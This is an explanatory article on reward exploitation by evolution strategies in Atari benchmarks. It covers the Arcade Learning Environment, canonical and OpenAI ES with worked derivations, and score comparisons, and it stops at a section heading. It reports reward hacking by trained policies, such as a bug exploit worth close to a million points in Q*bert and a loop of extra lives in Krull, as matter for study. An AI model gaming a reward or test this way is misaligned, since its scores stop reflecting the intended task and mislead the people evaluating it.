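# Reward exploitation by evolution strategies in game benchmarks

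## How a video game becomes a test for learning algorithms

Reward exploitation means getting a high score through behaviour that does not accomplish the intended task. It is also called "reward hacking" or "specification gaming". In *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018), for example, a neural network trained on the Atari game Q\*bert collected close to a million points through a bug in the game. Reward exploitation can occur wherever a program learns by trial and error and its trials are judged by a numerical score. Old video games are convenient for studying it because they are small and a person watching a recording can usually see where the points came from.

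An evolution strategy produced the Q\*bert player. This search method randomly changes copies of a network's parameters, plays the game with each changed copy, and moves the parameters towards the copies that scored best. The score is the only feedback the search gets from the game, so it matters where the score comes from.

### Why Atari games

The Atari 2600 is a home console from 1977, with a 1.19 MHz processor and 128 bytes of working memory. Naddaf's master's thesis at the University of Alberta, *Game-Independent AI Agents for Playing Atari 2600 Console Games* (2010), argued for using it as a research platform, for reasons that still hold. The console has many games, from shooters to chess. Naddaf put the total at over 900 titles, while *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing* (Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues, 2014) counted 418 original games. They all use the same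 joystick, which has nine positions (eight directions and the centre) and one button, pressed or not, giving 18 possible actions. A modern computer can run the games many times faster than the console did. The games also have "well-defined measures of success and failure", as Naddaf put it, usually a score that the game itself keeps.

In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) presented the software of the same name (ALE) as a public benchmark and argued that it was a fair one. Researchers who design both an algorithm and its test can shape the test to suit the algorithm without noticing. The Atari programmers had no learning algorithm in mind, so their games are free of that bias. This seems right, but because the programmers wrote their scoring rules for people, they had little reason to ask what would happen if a player repeated one manoeuvre thousands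 of times without a mistake.

Within a few years, hundreds of papers had used the ALE, according to Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. The most famous introduced the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a 2015 DeepMind program that reached human-level play in a large fraction of the games. The benchmark is still in use. The Farama Foundation, which now maintains the software, released a new version in May 2026, according to its *ALE Release Notes*. *AtariBench* (2026) uses 20 of the games to test vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) call the ALE a cornerstone of research on learning from reward, but complain that its fixed games make it hard to tell whether a program has learned how a game works or relies on brittle visual cues.

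### From a frame to a reward

The ALE is built on Stella, an open-source emulator, a program that imitates the console's hardware closely enough to run the original game code. Each play begins with a reset to the game's starting state. The learning program then receives the current screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and selects one of the 18 actions. Stella computes the next frame, which covers a sixtieth of a second of play. Most experimenters hold each action for four or five frames, so the program makes 12 to 15 decisions per second of game time.

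After each action, the ALE calculates the reward. The console stores the running score in its 128 bytes of memory, and the ALE needs a separate rule to find it in each game, so anyone who adds a game has to write reward and termination functions for it. The *Game Integration* guide for Gym Retro, a similar interface for other consoles, gives an example. For the game Airstriker, one file lists the memory addresses of the score (16712270), the number of lives (16712282) and the game-over signal (16712294), and a second file uses these variables to define the reward and the end of play. People write these files by hand, and the learning program's reward depends entirely on them.

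The reward for an action is usually the change in the game's score. If the score is 200 before the action and 225 after it, the reward is 25. If the score does not change, the reward is zero, regardless of how good the action was. In games against an opponent, such as Tennis, the reward can also be negative.

The *Arcade Learning Environment Technical Manual* (Machado, Hausknecht and Bellemare, 2018) includes an example program that runs the whole test in about a dozen lines. Until the game ends, the program picks a random action, passes it to the ALE, and adds the resulting reward to a running total. It then prints the total as the score. A learning algorithm chooses actions in a better way, but the rest of the program stays the same.

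The loop stops when the game ends, usually because the player has lost the last life, or when the episode reaches a frame cap, the maximum number of frames that the experimenter allows. Bellemare and colleagues included the cap because a few games might otherwise never finish. In Tennis, for example, a program can play forever by refusing to serve. They set the cap at 18,000 frames, or five minutes of play. Hausknecht and colleagues allowed 50,000 frames, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues allowed 25,000 steps. Current versions of the interface report the two endings separately, as "terminated" and "truncated". The difference matters for interpreting a score, because a program that was still collecting points at the cap would have scored more under a longer one.

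### The objective

A policy is the rule that maps what is on the screen to a joystick action. In nearly all the work covered here, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a list of numbers called parameters, written θ. The network that Chrabaszcz and colleagues used has about 1.7 million parameters. An episode is one play of a game, from the start to game over or the frame cap.

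Call the rewards in an episode of n steps r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₙ. The objective is the expected total score of the policy with parameters θ:

J(θ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ]

Here E is the average over everything that varies between episodes, including the length n. If each reward is the change in the counter, and sₜ is the counter after step t, the total reward is (s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (sₙ − sₙ₋₁) = sₙ − s₀, because the intermediate values cancel. If the counter starts at zero, J(θ) is the average score on the screen when play stops, regardless of how the counter got there.

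The original console had no source of randomness, so a fixed policy that always takes its top-rated action would play the same game every time. Experimenters therefore add some variation between episodes. Chrabaszcz and colleagues began each episode with up to 30 random idle actions, known as no-op starts, and judged each finished policy by its mean score over 30 episodes. The score of any single episode is a noisy sample of J(θ).

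### Two ways to raise it

A black-box optimiser tries a set of policy parameters and gets back only a score. It uses no gradient of the policy or the game, which means it does not calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the result. Evolution strategies are black-box optimisers, and neuroevolution is the broader term for training neural networks by any evolutionary method. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) spread the work over as many as 1,440 parallel workers and used only the total score from each episode. Such a method cannot distinguish an episode in which the network cleared three levels from one in which it stood in a corner shooting if the total scores are equal.

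Gradient-based reinforcement learning also uses the rewards within an episode. DQN trains a network to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. After an action, it compares the estimate with the reward that arrived plus its own estimate for the next screen. It then adjusts the network's parameters to shrink the gap, using backpropagation, the standard procedure for tracing an error back through a network. Other methods, such as A3C (also from DeepMind), adjust the probabilities of the actions directly. The gradient these methods use is that of their own network. They cannot backpropagate through the game itself because, as Salimans and colleagues point out, the learner has no access to the rules by which one game state leads to the next.

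Many gradient-based learners optimize a modified version of J(θ). They commonly discount later rewards, so a point now counts for more than a point a minute later. DQN also reduces every reward to its sign, so gains of 10 and 1,000 both count as 1. The results table still reports the raw total. Chrabaszcz and colleagues left the rewards at full size and noticed that their players favoured whatever gave the largest rewards, sometimes at the expense of the game's main aim.

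### The intended task

The intended task is what the benchmark's designers wanted the program to learn, as distinct from the number they score it on. For Q\*bert, the Farama Foundation's *Qbert*, the game's documentation page for ALE users, describes both. The player's goal is to change the colour of every cube on a pyramid by hopping on the cubes one at a time, while avoiding the creatures that live there. Points come from changing cubes to the right colour, completing a level, and defeating enemies. The goal and the score usually agree, but the player is supposed to avoid the creatures and yet earns points for defeating them, so the two differ slightly in the official description, even without a bug.

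The larger purpose of the ALE's designers was to find evidence of general competence, meaning that one algorithm could learn many different games without special preparation for any of them. The software doesn't measure this or check whether a program pursued the goal of a particular game, so researchers use the score as a proxy for both.

Machado and colleagues, several of whom had built the benchmark, warned that score "in and of itself, is not necessarily an indicator of AI progress", because in some games a program can do best by circling through a loop of small rewards and ignoring what people would regard as the main goal. They used the score anyway, since it was the most common measure and the one that allowed comparison with earlier work. That choice is defensible for a benchmark that has to cover 60 games, but a high score needs some interpretation before it counts as evidence of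 anything in particular.

### Four explanations of a high score

When a results table shows an impressive score for a game, the program may have done any of at least four things, and the table looks the same in each case.

A policy that scores highly may simply play well, and an unexpected method is not enough to make its play reward exploitation. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the best policy that Chrabaszcz and colleagues evolved opens a hole at one side of the wall and sends the ball through it, which earns many points in a short time. This is skilled play, because the object of the game is to knock out bricks and the policy does so.

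A program may also score well by finding a dull strategy that the rules happen to reward. One policy that Hausknecht and colleagues evolved for Kung Fu Master scored 99,800 points, against 65,130 for the best human score they could find. It stayed still and hit the enemies that came to it, whereas a human player would explore the map. The strategy is legal, and the game awards the points as programmed. Hausknecht and colleagues regarded such policies as roughly what to expect from an algorithm that optimises only the final score. Bellemare and colleagues found that in Tennis and Double Dunk, even a policy of not playing beat their learning programs, because it never lost a point.

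With a bug in the game, by contrast, the code on the cartridge does something its programmers did not intend, and the policy has found a sequence of moves that triggers it, as in the million-point Q\*bert case.

Finally, the fault may lie in the emulator or the test setup rather than in the game. The Farama Foundation lists corrections to the way the ALE ended episodes in Q\*bert (2017), detected lives in Gravitar (2019) and signalled the end of play in Chopper Command (2022). Such mistakes can change a score or prolong an episode for reasons unrelated to the game. A lack of randomness is a subtler weakness. If every episode starts in the same state and the same actions always have the same results, a program can score well by memorising a list of moves. Hausknecht and colleagues tested for this by replacing the screen with a fixed sequence of random noise, and the policies they evolved still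 did far better than random play.

Watching a recording will usually expose a dull strategy, and often a bug. Memorised moves can look exactly like skill, so detecting them requires changing the conditions and checking whether the score holds up. Bugs in the game and faults in the emulator can also look alike on the screen. Testing on the original console could in principle distinguish them, since only a bug in the game itself should still raise the score there.

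*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. It draws a coarser distinction, between misspecified fitness functions, where the experimenter asked for the wrong thing, and cases in which evolution exploits an unknown bug in software or hardware. The dull strategies belong to the first group, and bugs in the game or the emulator to the second. Separating game bugs from emulator bugs is useful for a benchmark because they need different repairs. The ALE's maintainers can correct their own code, but changing the cartridge would make it a different game, and new scores would no longer be comparable with old ones.

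Some cases are hard to classify. In Krull, Hausknecht and colleagues found a policy that repeats a sequence of play across several screens and receives an extra life each time, so only the frame cap limits its score. Most Atari games grant extra lives at rising score thresholds, which makes such a cycle harder to sustain. Hausknecht and colleagues thought the Krull loop was probably a design flaw, but it could equally be a generous rule whose consequences nobody had worked out, and it is impossible to tell which from the code alone.

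## How evolution strategies train a game-playing network

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced evolution strategies in the 1960s and 1970s for problems with many continuous parameters, as Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues recount in *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011). Training a game-playing network is such a problem because the network has many real-valued parameters.

Two versions of evolution strategies (ES) matter for Atari. Canonical ES is a simple form from the 1970s that Chrabaszcz and colleagues revived in 2018, and it produced the million-point Q\*bert player. Salimans and colleagues published OpenAI ES in 2017. Both generate candidates in nearly the same way and differ mainly in how they use the candidates' scores to update the network.

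### Canonical ES

The experimenter first chooses three numbers. λ is the number of candidates to try in each iteration, μ is the number of top candidates to use, and σ, the step size, sets how large the random changes are. Each iteration then has four steps:

1. Draw λ noise vectors ε₁, ε₂ and so on. Each contains one random number for every parameter in the network, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
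2. For each noise vector, add σεᵢ to the current parameters θₜ and play one episode with the resulting network. Record the total score, F(θₜ + σεᵢ).
3. Sort the noise vectors by score, with the best first.
4. Move the parameters by a weighted sum of the best μ noise vectors: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + …), where ε₁ now belongs to the best candidate, ε₂ to the second best, and so on up to the μ-th.

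The weights depend only on a candidate's place in the ranking:

wᵢ = (log(μ + 0.5) − log i) / Σⱼ (log(μ + 0.5) − log j), with j running from 1 to μ

The weights add up to 1, so the new parameter vector is the weighted mean of the best μ candidates. For μ = 3, the numerators are log 3.5 − log 1 = 1.253, log 3.5 − log 2 = 0.560 and log 3.5 − log 3 = 0.154. Dividing each by their sum, 1.967, gives weights of about 0.64, 0.28 and 0.08.

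Suppose one of the network's parameters is 1.00, σ is 0.1, and the noise on this parameter was +1.2 in the best candidate, −0.4 in the second and +0.5 in the third. The weighted sum is 0.64 × 1.2 − 0.28 × 0.4 + 0.08 × 0.5, or about 0.70. Multiplying by σ gives 0.07, so the parameter moves to 1.07. The algorithm updates every other parameter in the same way, with the same three weights.

With μ = 50, the value that Chrabaszcz and colleagues settled on, the best candidate has a weight of about 8%, the top ten together have about half the total weight, and the fiftieth has 0.02%. The other 748 of the 798 candidates have no influence, so selection is strict. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, a tutorial on a more elaborate method, suggests keeping about half of the candidates as a simple and reasonable setting.

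The new θ is an average of networks that played, so it has never played a game itself and could be worse than any of them. Canonical ES also discards the old θ every time, even if all the candidates scored below it. This is comma selection, named after the notation (μ, λ)-ES. It lets the search move away from a θ that only looked good because of a lucky episode, which is useful when each candidate plays just once.

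### OpenAI ES

OpenAI ES replaces the weighted mean with an estimated gradient, the direction in which the expected score rises fastest. In the form that Chrabaszcz and colleagues give, an iteration goes as follows:

1. Draw λ/2 noise vectors.
2. Play one episode with θₜ + σεᵢ and one with θₜ − σεᵢ for each of them, which makes λ episodes in mirrored pairs.
3. Replace the λ scores with their ranks, scaled to lie between 0 for the worst and just under 1 for the best.
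4. Estimate the gradient as g = (1/(σλ)) Σ rᵢεᵢ, summing over all λ candidates and counting the noise of a mirrored candidate as −εᵢ.
5. Pass g to an optimiser, which computes the change in θ.

In a mirrored pair, the two terms of the sum combine into (r⁺ − r⁻)ε, where r⁺ and r⁻ are the ranks from adding and subtracting the noise ε. If adding the noise gave the better rank, θ moves along ε, and otherwise it moves the opposite way. Pairing reduces the variance of the estimate. It also means that adding a constant to every rank has no effect, because the constant cancels within each pair.

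Another one-parameter example uses σ = 0.1 and two pairs of episodes. The first pair's noise value is 1.2, and it scores 500 with the noise added and 200 with it subtracted. The second pair's noise value is 0.4, and its scores are 300 and 350, respectively. From worst to best, the four scores are 200, 300, 350 and 500, and their scaled ranks are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The first pair contributes (0.75 − 0) × 1.2 = 0.9 and the second (0.25 − 0.5) × 0.4 = −0.1. Their sum, 0.8, divided by σλ = 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, gives g = 2. Plain gradient ascent with a learning rate of 0.01 would raise the parameter by 0.02.

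The optimiser is usually Adam or gradient descent with momentum, which both smooth the steps by combining the latest gradient with earlier ones. Salimans and colleagues also used weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at each update. Without it, the parameters can grow so large that noise of a fixed size barely changes what the network does. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran canonical ES without mirrored pairs, weight decay or an optimiser.

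### Where the gradient estimate comes from

Evolution strategies estimate a gradient from game scores alone, even though the slope of the score with respect to the network's parameters θ is zero or undefined almost everywhere. An Atari policy usually plays its top-rated action, so a tiny change in θ often changes no action and leaves the score as it was. A slightly larger change may alter one action and lose a life. The score is therefore constant over small regions of θ and jumps between them.

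OpenAI ES gets around this by optimising a blurred version of the score, the average over a cloud of candidates centred on θ:

J̃(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

This average changes smoothly with θ, because a small shift in the centre of the cloud only slightly changes the share of candidates on each terrace. Deriving its gradient takes four steps.

Write z = θ + σε for a candidate and p(z; θ) for the probability density of drawing it. Then J̃(θ) = ∫ F(z) p(z; θ) dz. Only the density depends on θ, so the gradient is

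∇J̃(θ) = ∫ F(z) ∇p(z; θ) dz

Because ∇log p = ∇p / p, ∇p can be replaced with p ∇log p. The integral is then an average over the cloud again:

∇J̃(θ) = E[F(z) ∇log p(z; θ)]

For normally distributed noise, log p is −|z − θ|²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to θ is (z − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Therefore

∇J̃(θ) = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε]

Replacing the expectation with an average over λ episodes gives (1/(σλ)) Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ. The fourth step of OpenAI ES uses this formula with ranks in place of raw scores. Because the method never differentiates F, it needs no access to the game's internal workings, and the policy can contain steps that have no derivative.

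The substitution of p ∇log p for ∇p, which Wierstra and colleagues call the log-likelihood trick, is also the basis of REINFORCE, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. In REINFORCE the policy gives a probability for each action and the program draws its actions at random. With R for the episode's total reward and a for the whole sequence of actions, the gradient is

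∇J(θ) = E[R ∇log p(a; θ)]

The formulas for REINFORCE and evolution strategies both multiply a score by the gradient of a log-probability. REINFORCE draws a random action at every step, while an evolution strategy draws one random network and uses it for the whole episode.

Salimans and colleagues compared how episode length affects REINFORCE and evolution strategies. In REINFORCE, log p(a; θ) is a sum with one term for each action, so the variance of the gradient estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. An evolution strategy draws noise only once per episode, so its variance does not grow in this way. They assumed that both methods explore to a similar extent and that no single action has much effect on the total reward. Gradient-based methods can also reduce their variance by discounting later rewards, but this biases the estimate when actions have long-lasting effects.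 To test the effect of episode length, Salimans and colleagues trained Pong players that held each action for one, two, three or four frames, which changed the number of decisions per game by up to a factor of four. The learning curves looked similar, and every run converged in around 100 updates.

The number of parameters poses a different difficulty for an evolution strategy. For small σ, the algorithm in effect measures the slope of the score along random directions, and 798 candidates can cover only a tiny fraction of the directions in a space with 1.7 million dimensions. Theory suggests that, for general non-smooth problems, the number of steps required grows in proportion to the dimension. Salimans and colleagues argued that the difficulty of the task matters more than the parameter count. If every input of a linear model is duplicated, the model has twice as many parameters but the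 problem is no harder, and with suitably rescaled noise and learning rate the algorithm behaves exactly as before. They also got slightly better Atari results from a larger network than from a smaller one. The argument is plausible for highly redundant networks, but it can't be used to predict how difficult a particular game is.

### Why the scores become ranks

Fitness shaping, or rank shaping, replaces raw scores with a function of their ranks. Researchers usually do this to limit the effect of extreme scores. When scores fluctuate wildly, a few extreme values dominate the estimated gradient, and the search can become unstable or settle too early, according to *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012). In the four-episode example above, raising the best score from 500 to 500,000 would make an estimate based on raw scores more than 1,700 times larger, but with ranks, g would still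 be 2. The canonical ES update would also stay the same, because its weights do not depend on the winning margin.

Ranks also make the step independent of a game's scoring scale. A perfect game of Pong is worth 21 points, and some players of Atlantis score over a million, yet Salimans and colleagues used the same training settings for all their Atari games. DQN instead clips each reward to its sign before learning, which can change which of two episodes looks better. Rank shaping compares episodes by their total unclipped rewards, so the episode with more points always ranks higher.

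Canonical ES and OpenAI ES are closely related when both are written in terms of ranks. Wierstra and colleagues replace the scores in the gradient formula with "utilities", numbers that depend only on rank, and their preferred utilities fall off logarithmically, much like the weights of canonical ES. They also use the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution of candidates. When σ is fixed and equal in all directions, this correction multiplies the gradient by σ². The step is then σ times a weighted sum of noise vectors, which is the canonical update. The canonical rule from the 1970s can therefore be read as a natural-gradient step with a particular choice of utilities. In practice, it differs from OpenAI ES because it ignores every candidate outside the top μ, while OpenAI ES also moves away from the worst candidates.

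With ranking, the derivation no longer strictly applies. *Evolutionary One-Step Generators*, a 2026 paper that uses mirrored pairs and centred ranks to train generators of molecules and other discrete designs, warns that a rank-shaped direction is not an unbiased estimate of the gradient. Other shaping rules are also in use. *EA4LLM* (2025) scales the ranks to run from −1 to 1, and *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) keeps only the sign of the score difference within each mirrored pair, so small and large positive differences both count as 1. Wierstra and colleagues found that, in their experience, the exact choice was not crucial as long as it was monotonic and based on ranks.

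### Spreading the work over many processors

The episodes within an iteration are independent, so hundreds of processors can play them at the same time. Communication between processors could be an obstacle, because each noise vector has as many entries as the network has parameters. For 1.7 million parameters stored as 32-bit numbers, each candidate's vector takes up about 7 megabytes, and the vectors for 798 candidates total over 5 gigabytes per iteration.

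Salimans and colleagues had each worker send out only its score after playing its episode. The workers can reconstruct each other's noise because a computer's random numbers come from a deterministic procedure that starts from a number called a seed, and every worker knows the others' seeds. Each worker rebuilds everyone's noise, applies the update formula, and arrives at the same new θ. To save time, the workers create one large block of noise at the start of training and read from random positions in it for each candidate. Noise vectors from different iterations can therefore overlap, which caused no problems in practice. Chrabaszcz and colleagues adopted the same technique for canonical ES.

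Work after the Atari experiments still uses this trick. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applies the OpenAI ES design to fine-tuning large language models, where storing many perturbed copies would take far more memory. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) describes how an implementation can store only one copy. It adds noise to the model's weights, scores the model, regenerates the noise from its seed, and subtracts it. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) also builds the noise for each weight matrix from much smaller matrices, which saves memory when a graphics processor evaluates the whole population at once.

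The second piece of shared engineering is a change to the network. Salimans and colleagues found that when they added noise to the standard DeepMind networks, the resulting policies in some games always took the same action, whatever was on the screen. A population of such policies is nearly useless, because the search can learn only if some candidates do better than others. They addressed this with virtual batch normalisation. Ordinary batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and spread over a batch of inputs. The virtual kind always uses the same reference batch, chosen at the start of training. This makes an untrained network more sensitive to small differences between screens, so its actions vary enough to earn an occasional reward.

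Chrabaszcz and colleagues collected their reference batch by playing random actions and saving each screen state with a probability of 1% until they had 128. Passing these states through every candidate network adds little computation compared with the thousands of decisions in a typical episode.

### The 2018 training set-up

Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared canonical ES with OpenAI ES on eight games: Alien, Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. OpenAI had not released its code for Atari, so they wrote their own version of OpenAI ES with advice from Tim Salimans.

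The software processes the screen images before passing them to the network. It takes every fourth frame and combines it with the frame just before it, keeping the brighter value of each pixel, because the console draws some objects only on alternate frames. It then converts the result to greyscale, shrinks it to 84 × 84 pixels, and stacks the last four images so that the network can detect motion. In Space Invaders it takes every third frame, because the laser would otherwise be invisible.

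The network follows the original DQN design. Three convolutional layers detect local patterns in the image, followed by a layer of 512 units and one output for each available action. The connections into the 512 units contain 1.6 million of the network's roughly 1.7 million parameters. The policy always plays the action with the highest output, so all the randomness in the search comes from the parameter noise, and the variation in the game comes from the no-op starts.

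Each training run used 400 CPUs for 10 hours. One CPU tested the current θ, and the other 399 each evaluated two candidates per iteration, so λ = 2 × 399 = 798. The paper labels these runs "5 hours" because 800 CPUs would have needed half the time. It also reports "1 hour" results, saved after two hours or a billion training frames, whichever came first. These were for comparison with Salimans and colleagues, who had trained on 51 games for a billion frames each, taking about an hour per game on 720 CPUs. The main comparison included three runs for each algorithm on each game, for a total of 48 runs and 192,000 CPU-hours, or about 22 years on a single CPU.

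Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested μ values of 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 400 in a preliminary study. The best value differed from game to game, but they used 50 for every game. They first let σ adapt during training, as canonical ES normally does. A run could complete at most a few thousand updates in the time available, and with so many parameters σ hardly changed, so they kept it constant instead. Neither version of the paper gives the value of σ, although the code is public.

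Three further choices affect what kinds of play the search can find. First, an episode continues through all of the player's lives instead of stopping at the first death. Chrabaszcz and colleagues chose this to allow strategies that span several lives. Second, an episode can last up to 25,000 steps, which is almost 28 minutes of play if a step is one decision lasting four frames, as the description suggests. This limit stays fixed during training, whereas Salimans and colleagues adjusted theirs, for example to twice the current average episode length, so that processors would not sit idle waiting for a few long games to finish. Chrabaszcz and colleagues thought this difference was the main reason their OpenAI ES scores differed from the published ones, since a fixed long limit favours policies that do well over a long game from the beginning. Third, the rewards are unclipped, so one 500-point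 event counts as much as fifty 10-point events.

### Other black-box optimisers

Several other methods have trained Atari players from scores alone. They differ in what they vary at random and what they carry forward to the next iteration.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) is the best-known modern evolution strategy. Like canonical ES, it moves to a weighted mean of the best candidates, but it also keeps a covariance matrix, which records how far to vary each parameter and which parameters to vary together. It updates this matrix so that later noise favours directions that have recently produced better candidates. Hansen compares the effect to that of a quasi-Newton method, which uses the curvature of the objective to choose better steps. The matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so a network with 1.7 million parameters would need about 1.4 trillion distinct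 entries. Full CMA-ES is therefore practical only for small networks. Hausknecht and colleagues ran it only on a compact representation of the screen in which people had labelled the objects beforehand.

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of separate networks instead of one central θ. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) used a very simple one on Atari, with networks of over four million parameters. In each generation, the 20 best of about 1,000 networks become parents. The program produces each child by picking a parent at random and adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to its parameters. It never averages networks, and it copies the best one unchanged into the next generation (elitism). Because a lucky episode could make a weaker network look best, the top ten each play 30 more episodes before the program chooses which one to copy.

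Many genetic algorithms also use crossover, which builds a child from the parameters of two or more parents, but Such and colleagues left it out for simplicity. Their algorithm did not need virtual batch normalisation because its mutations produced varied enough behaviour without it. They extended the seed idea by storing each network as the list of seeds that generated its starting parameters and every later mutation, so a network with millions of parameters fits into a few thousand bytes.

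Hausknecht and colleagues tested what they call conventional neuroevolution, a genetic algorithm with crossover that changes a network's weights but not its layout. NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) changes the layout as well. It starts with very simple networks and adds units and connections by mutation. Each connection carries a historical marker, so the program can match corresponding parts when it crosses two networks with different layouts. NEAT also groups similar networks into species, which protects new structures from elimination while their weights improve.

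HyperNEAT uses NEAT to evolve a small network that generates the weights of a much larger one. The small network takes the positions of two units in the large network as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Neighbouring parts of the screen can therefore get related weights without the search finding each one separately. Hausknecht and colleagues used HyperNEAT to evolve networks with over 900,000 weights that played from pixels. At that size, crossover made their other methods too slow. Each of their experiments ran for 150 generations of 100 networks, or 15,000 episodes per game.

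Genetic programming evolves a program instead of the weights of a network. A candidate program might read values from the screen and output an action, using either a tree of arithmetic operations and conditions or a list of instructions. Mutation changes an instruction, crossover swaps pieces of code between two parents, and the best-scoring programs produce the next generation.

Random search, the simplest method, draws complete networks independently of earlier results, plays each one, and keeps the best so far. Such et al. included it as a baseline, drawing networks from the same distribution as the first generation of their genetic algorithm and allowing about the same number of game frames. Any advantage the genetic algorithm has over random search must therefore come from selection and mutation.

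## How well evolution strategies and other black-box optimisers play

Given hundreds of processors, an evolution strategy can learn to play many Atari games in about an hour. Depending on the game, it may score far above a gradient-based method or below random search, and it usually needs more frames than gradient-based methods do. The large comparisons date from 2017 to 2019. Studies from 2025 and 2026 are smaller or use other games, and their results mostly fit the older pattern.

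### The 2017 comparison with A3C

Salimans and colleagues compared their billion-frame OpenAI ES runs with published scores for A3C after one day of training, or 320 million frames. ES scored higher in 23 of the 51 games and lower in 28. Both methods needed about the same amount of neural-network computation despite the difference in frames, because ES does no backpropagation and does not train a second network output to estimate future reward. ES needed three to ten times as much data to match A3C's final score in most games.

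ES and A3C won similar numbers of games, but the margins were large in both directions. ES scored 11,200 in Kangaroo to A3C's 106, and 760 in Venture to A3C's 19. In Breakout, however, ES scored 9.5 to A3C's 551.6, and in Demon Attack it scored 1,166.5 to A3C's 84,997.5.

The test conditions also differed. A3C's published scores come from episodes starting from positions sampled from human play, as Such and colleagues point out, while ES played from no-op starts like those it had trained on. That probably favoured ES. But Salimans and colleagues also trained A2C, a version of A3C whose parallel workers update the network in step, and tested it the same way as ES. A2C scored 368.5 in Breakout and 0 in Venture, so the large gaps in these two games do not come from the starting positions.

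### Genetic algorithms and random search

Later in 2017, Such and colleagues tested their simple genetic algorithm on 13 games. They picked nine because ES had done especially well or badly on them, and took the other four in alphabetical order from the ALE's list. They ran the algorithm five times on each game, using a billion frames per run. They then tested the best network from each run on 200 new episodes and reported the median of the five results. The table gives scores for seven of the games. The DQN and A3C scores come from earlier publications, with A3C trained for about four days.

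| Game | DQN | A3C | OpenAI ES | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 279,987 | 911,091 | 1,267,410 | 76,273 | 26,371 |
| Enduro | 729 | −82 | 95 | 60 | 36 |
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 4,536 | 1,164 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 3,790 | 1,099 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 798 | 503 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −6,502 | −7,679 |
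| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 969 | 488 |

A3C had the best score in four of the 13 games, and DQN, ES and the genetic algorithm each had the best score in three. Compared with each of the other three methods separately, the genetic algorithm scored higher in six games. It took about four hours on one desktop computer with 48 processor cores and four graphics cards, whereas DQN took seven to ten days. With six billion frames instead of one billion, the genetic algorithm's score rose in every game, and in most games it was still rising at the end.

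Random search did surprisingly well. It beat DQN in Frostbite, Skiing and Venture, ES in Amidar, Frostbite and Skiing, and A3C in six games. In Frostbite, the player jumps up and down rows of moving icebergs to build an igloo, then enters it for a large reward. One randomly drawn network jumped down four rows and back up three times, finished the igloo and went straight in. It then repeated this on a harder level, collecting food on the way. It scored 3,620, and its median over 200 test episodes was 3,170, so the high score was not just luck with one starting state. DQN averaged 797 after more than a week of training.

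Such and colleagues concluded that some games that seem hard because well-known algorithms score poorly on them may be quite easy. They also suggested that good policies are common near the point where training starts. The genetic algorithm beat the final DQN score in Skiing and Venture within its first generation, before any selection had taken place. Selection and mutation still helped, since the genetic algorithm outscored random search in all 13 games, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. The Frostbite case shows that even a well-known algorithm can score lower than the best of many random guesses.

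### Canonical ES against OpenAI ES

In 2018, Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared OpenAI ES with canonical ES on eight games to see whether the more elaborate parts of OpenAI ES were necessary. For each game, they ranked each algorithm's three runs by score and compared best with best, middle with middle and worst with worst, which gave 24 pairs. They tested each pair for a significant difference using 30 episodes per network. After the full training time, canonical ES was significantly better in 9 pairs and significantly worse in 7, with no significant difference in the other 8.

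Runs with identical settings often ended far apart. These are the mean scores after the full training time in four of the games:

| Game | Canonical ES, three runs | OpenAI ES, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,591 / 965 / 704 | 4,617 / 1,306 / 714 |
| Breakout | 105.7 / 80.0 / 12.7 | 26.1 / 19.4 / 14.2 |
| Pong | 21.0 / 11.2 / −9.8 | 21.0 / 21.0 / 21.0 |
| Seaquest | 2,850 / 1,203 / 947 | 1,424 / 1,040 / 960 |

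In Pong, one run of the canonical evolution strategy produced a perfect player and another produced a player that lost on average. Scores also varied widely between episodes played by the same network. The best Breakout network averaged 105.7 points over 30 episodes, with a standard deviation of 158, and from some starting states it lost quickly with only a few points.

The significance tests over thirty episodes can show that one trained network plays better than another, but not that one algorithm is better, because repeating the training might reverse the order. With only three training runs per algorithm and game, the result supports little more than the conclusion that canonical ES is competitive. The spread between runs also weakens the 2017 count of 23 wins and 28 losses, because Salimans and colleagues reported only one ES run per game. Fuks, Awad and colleagues noted this two years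 later in *An Evolution Strategy with Progressive Episode Lengths for Playing Games*.

With extra training, canonical ES improved significantly between the "1 hour" and "5 hours" results in 16 of 24 runs. But the training curves of both algorithms were often flat for long periods, and recordings of the games showed why.

### Stuck in Seaquest and Enduro

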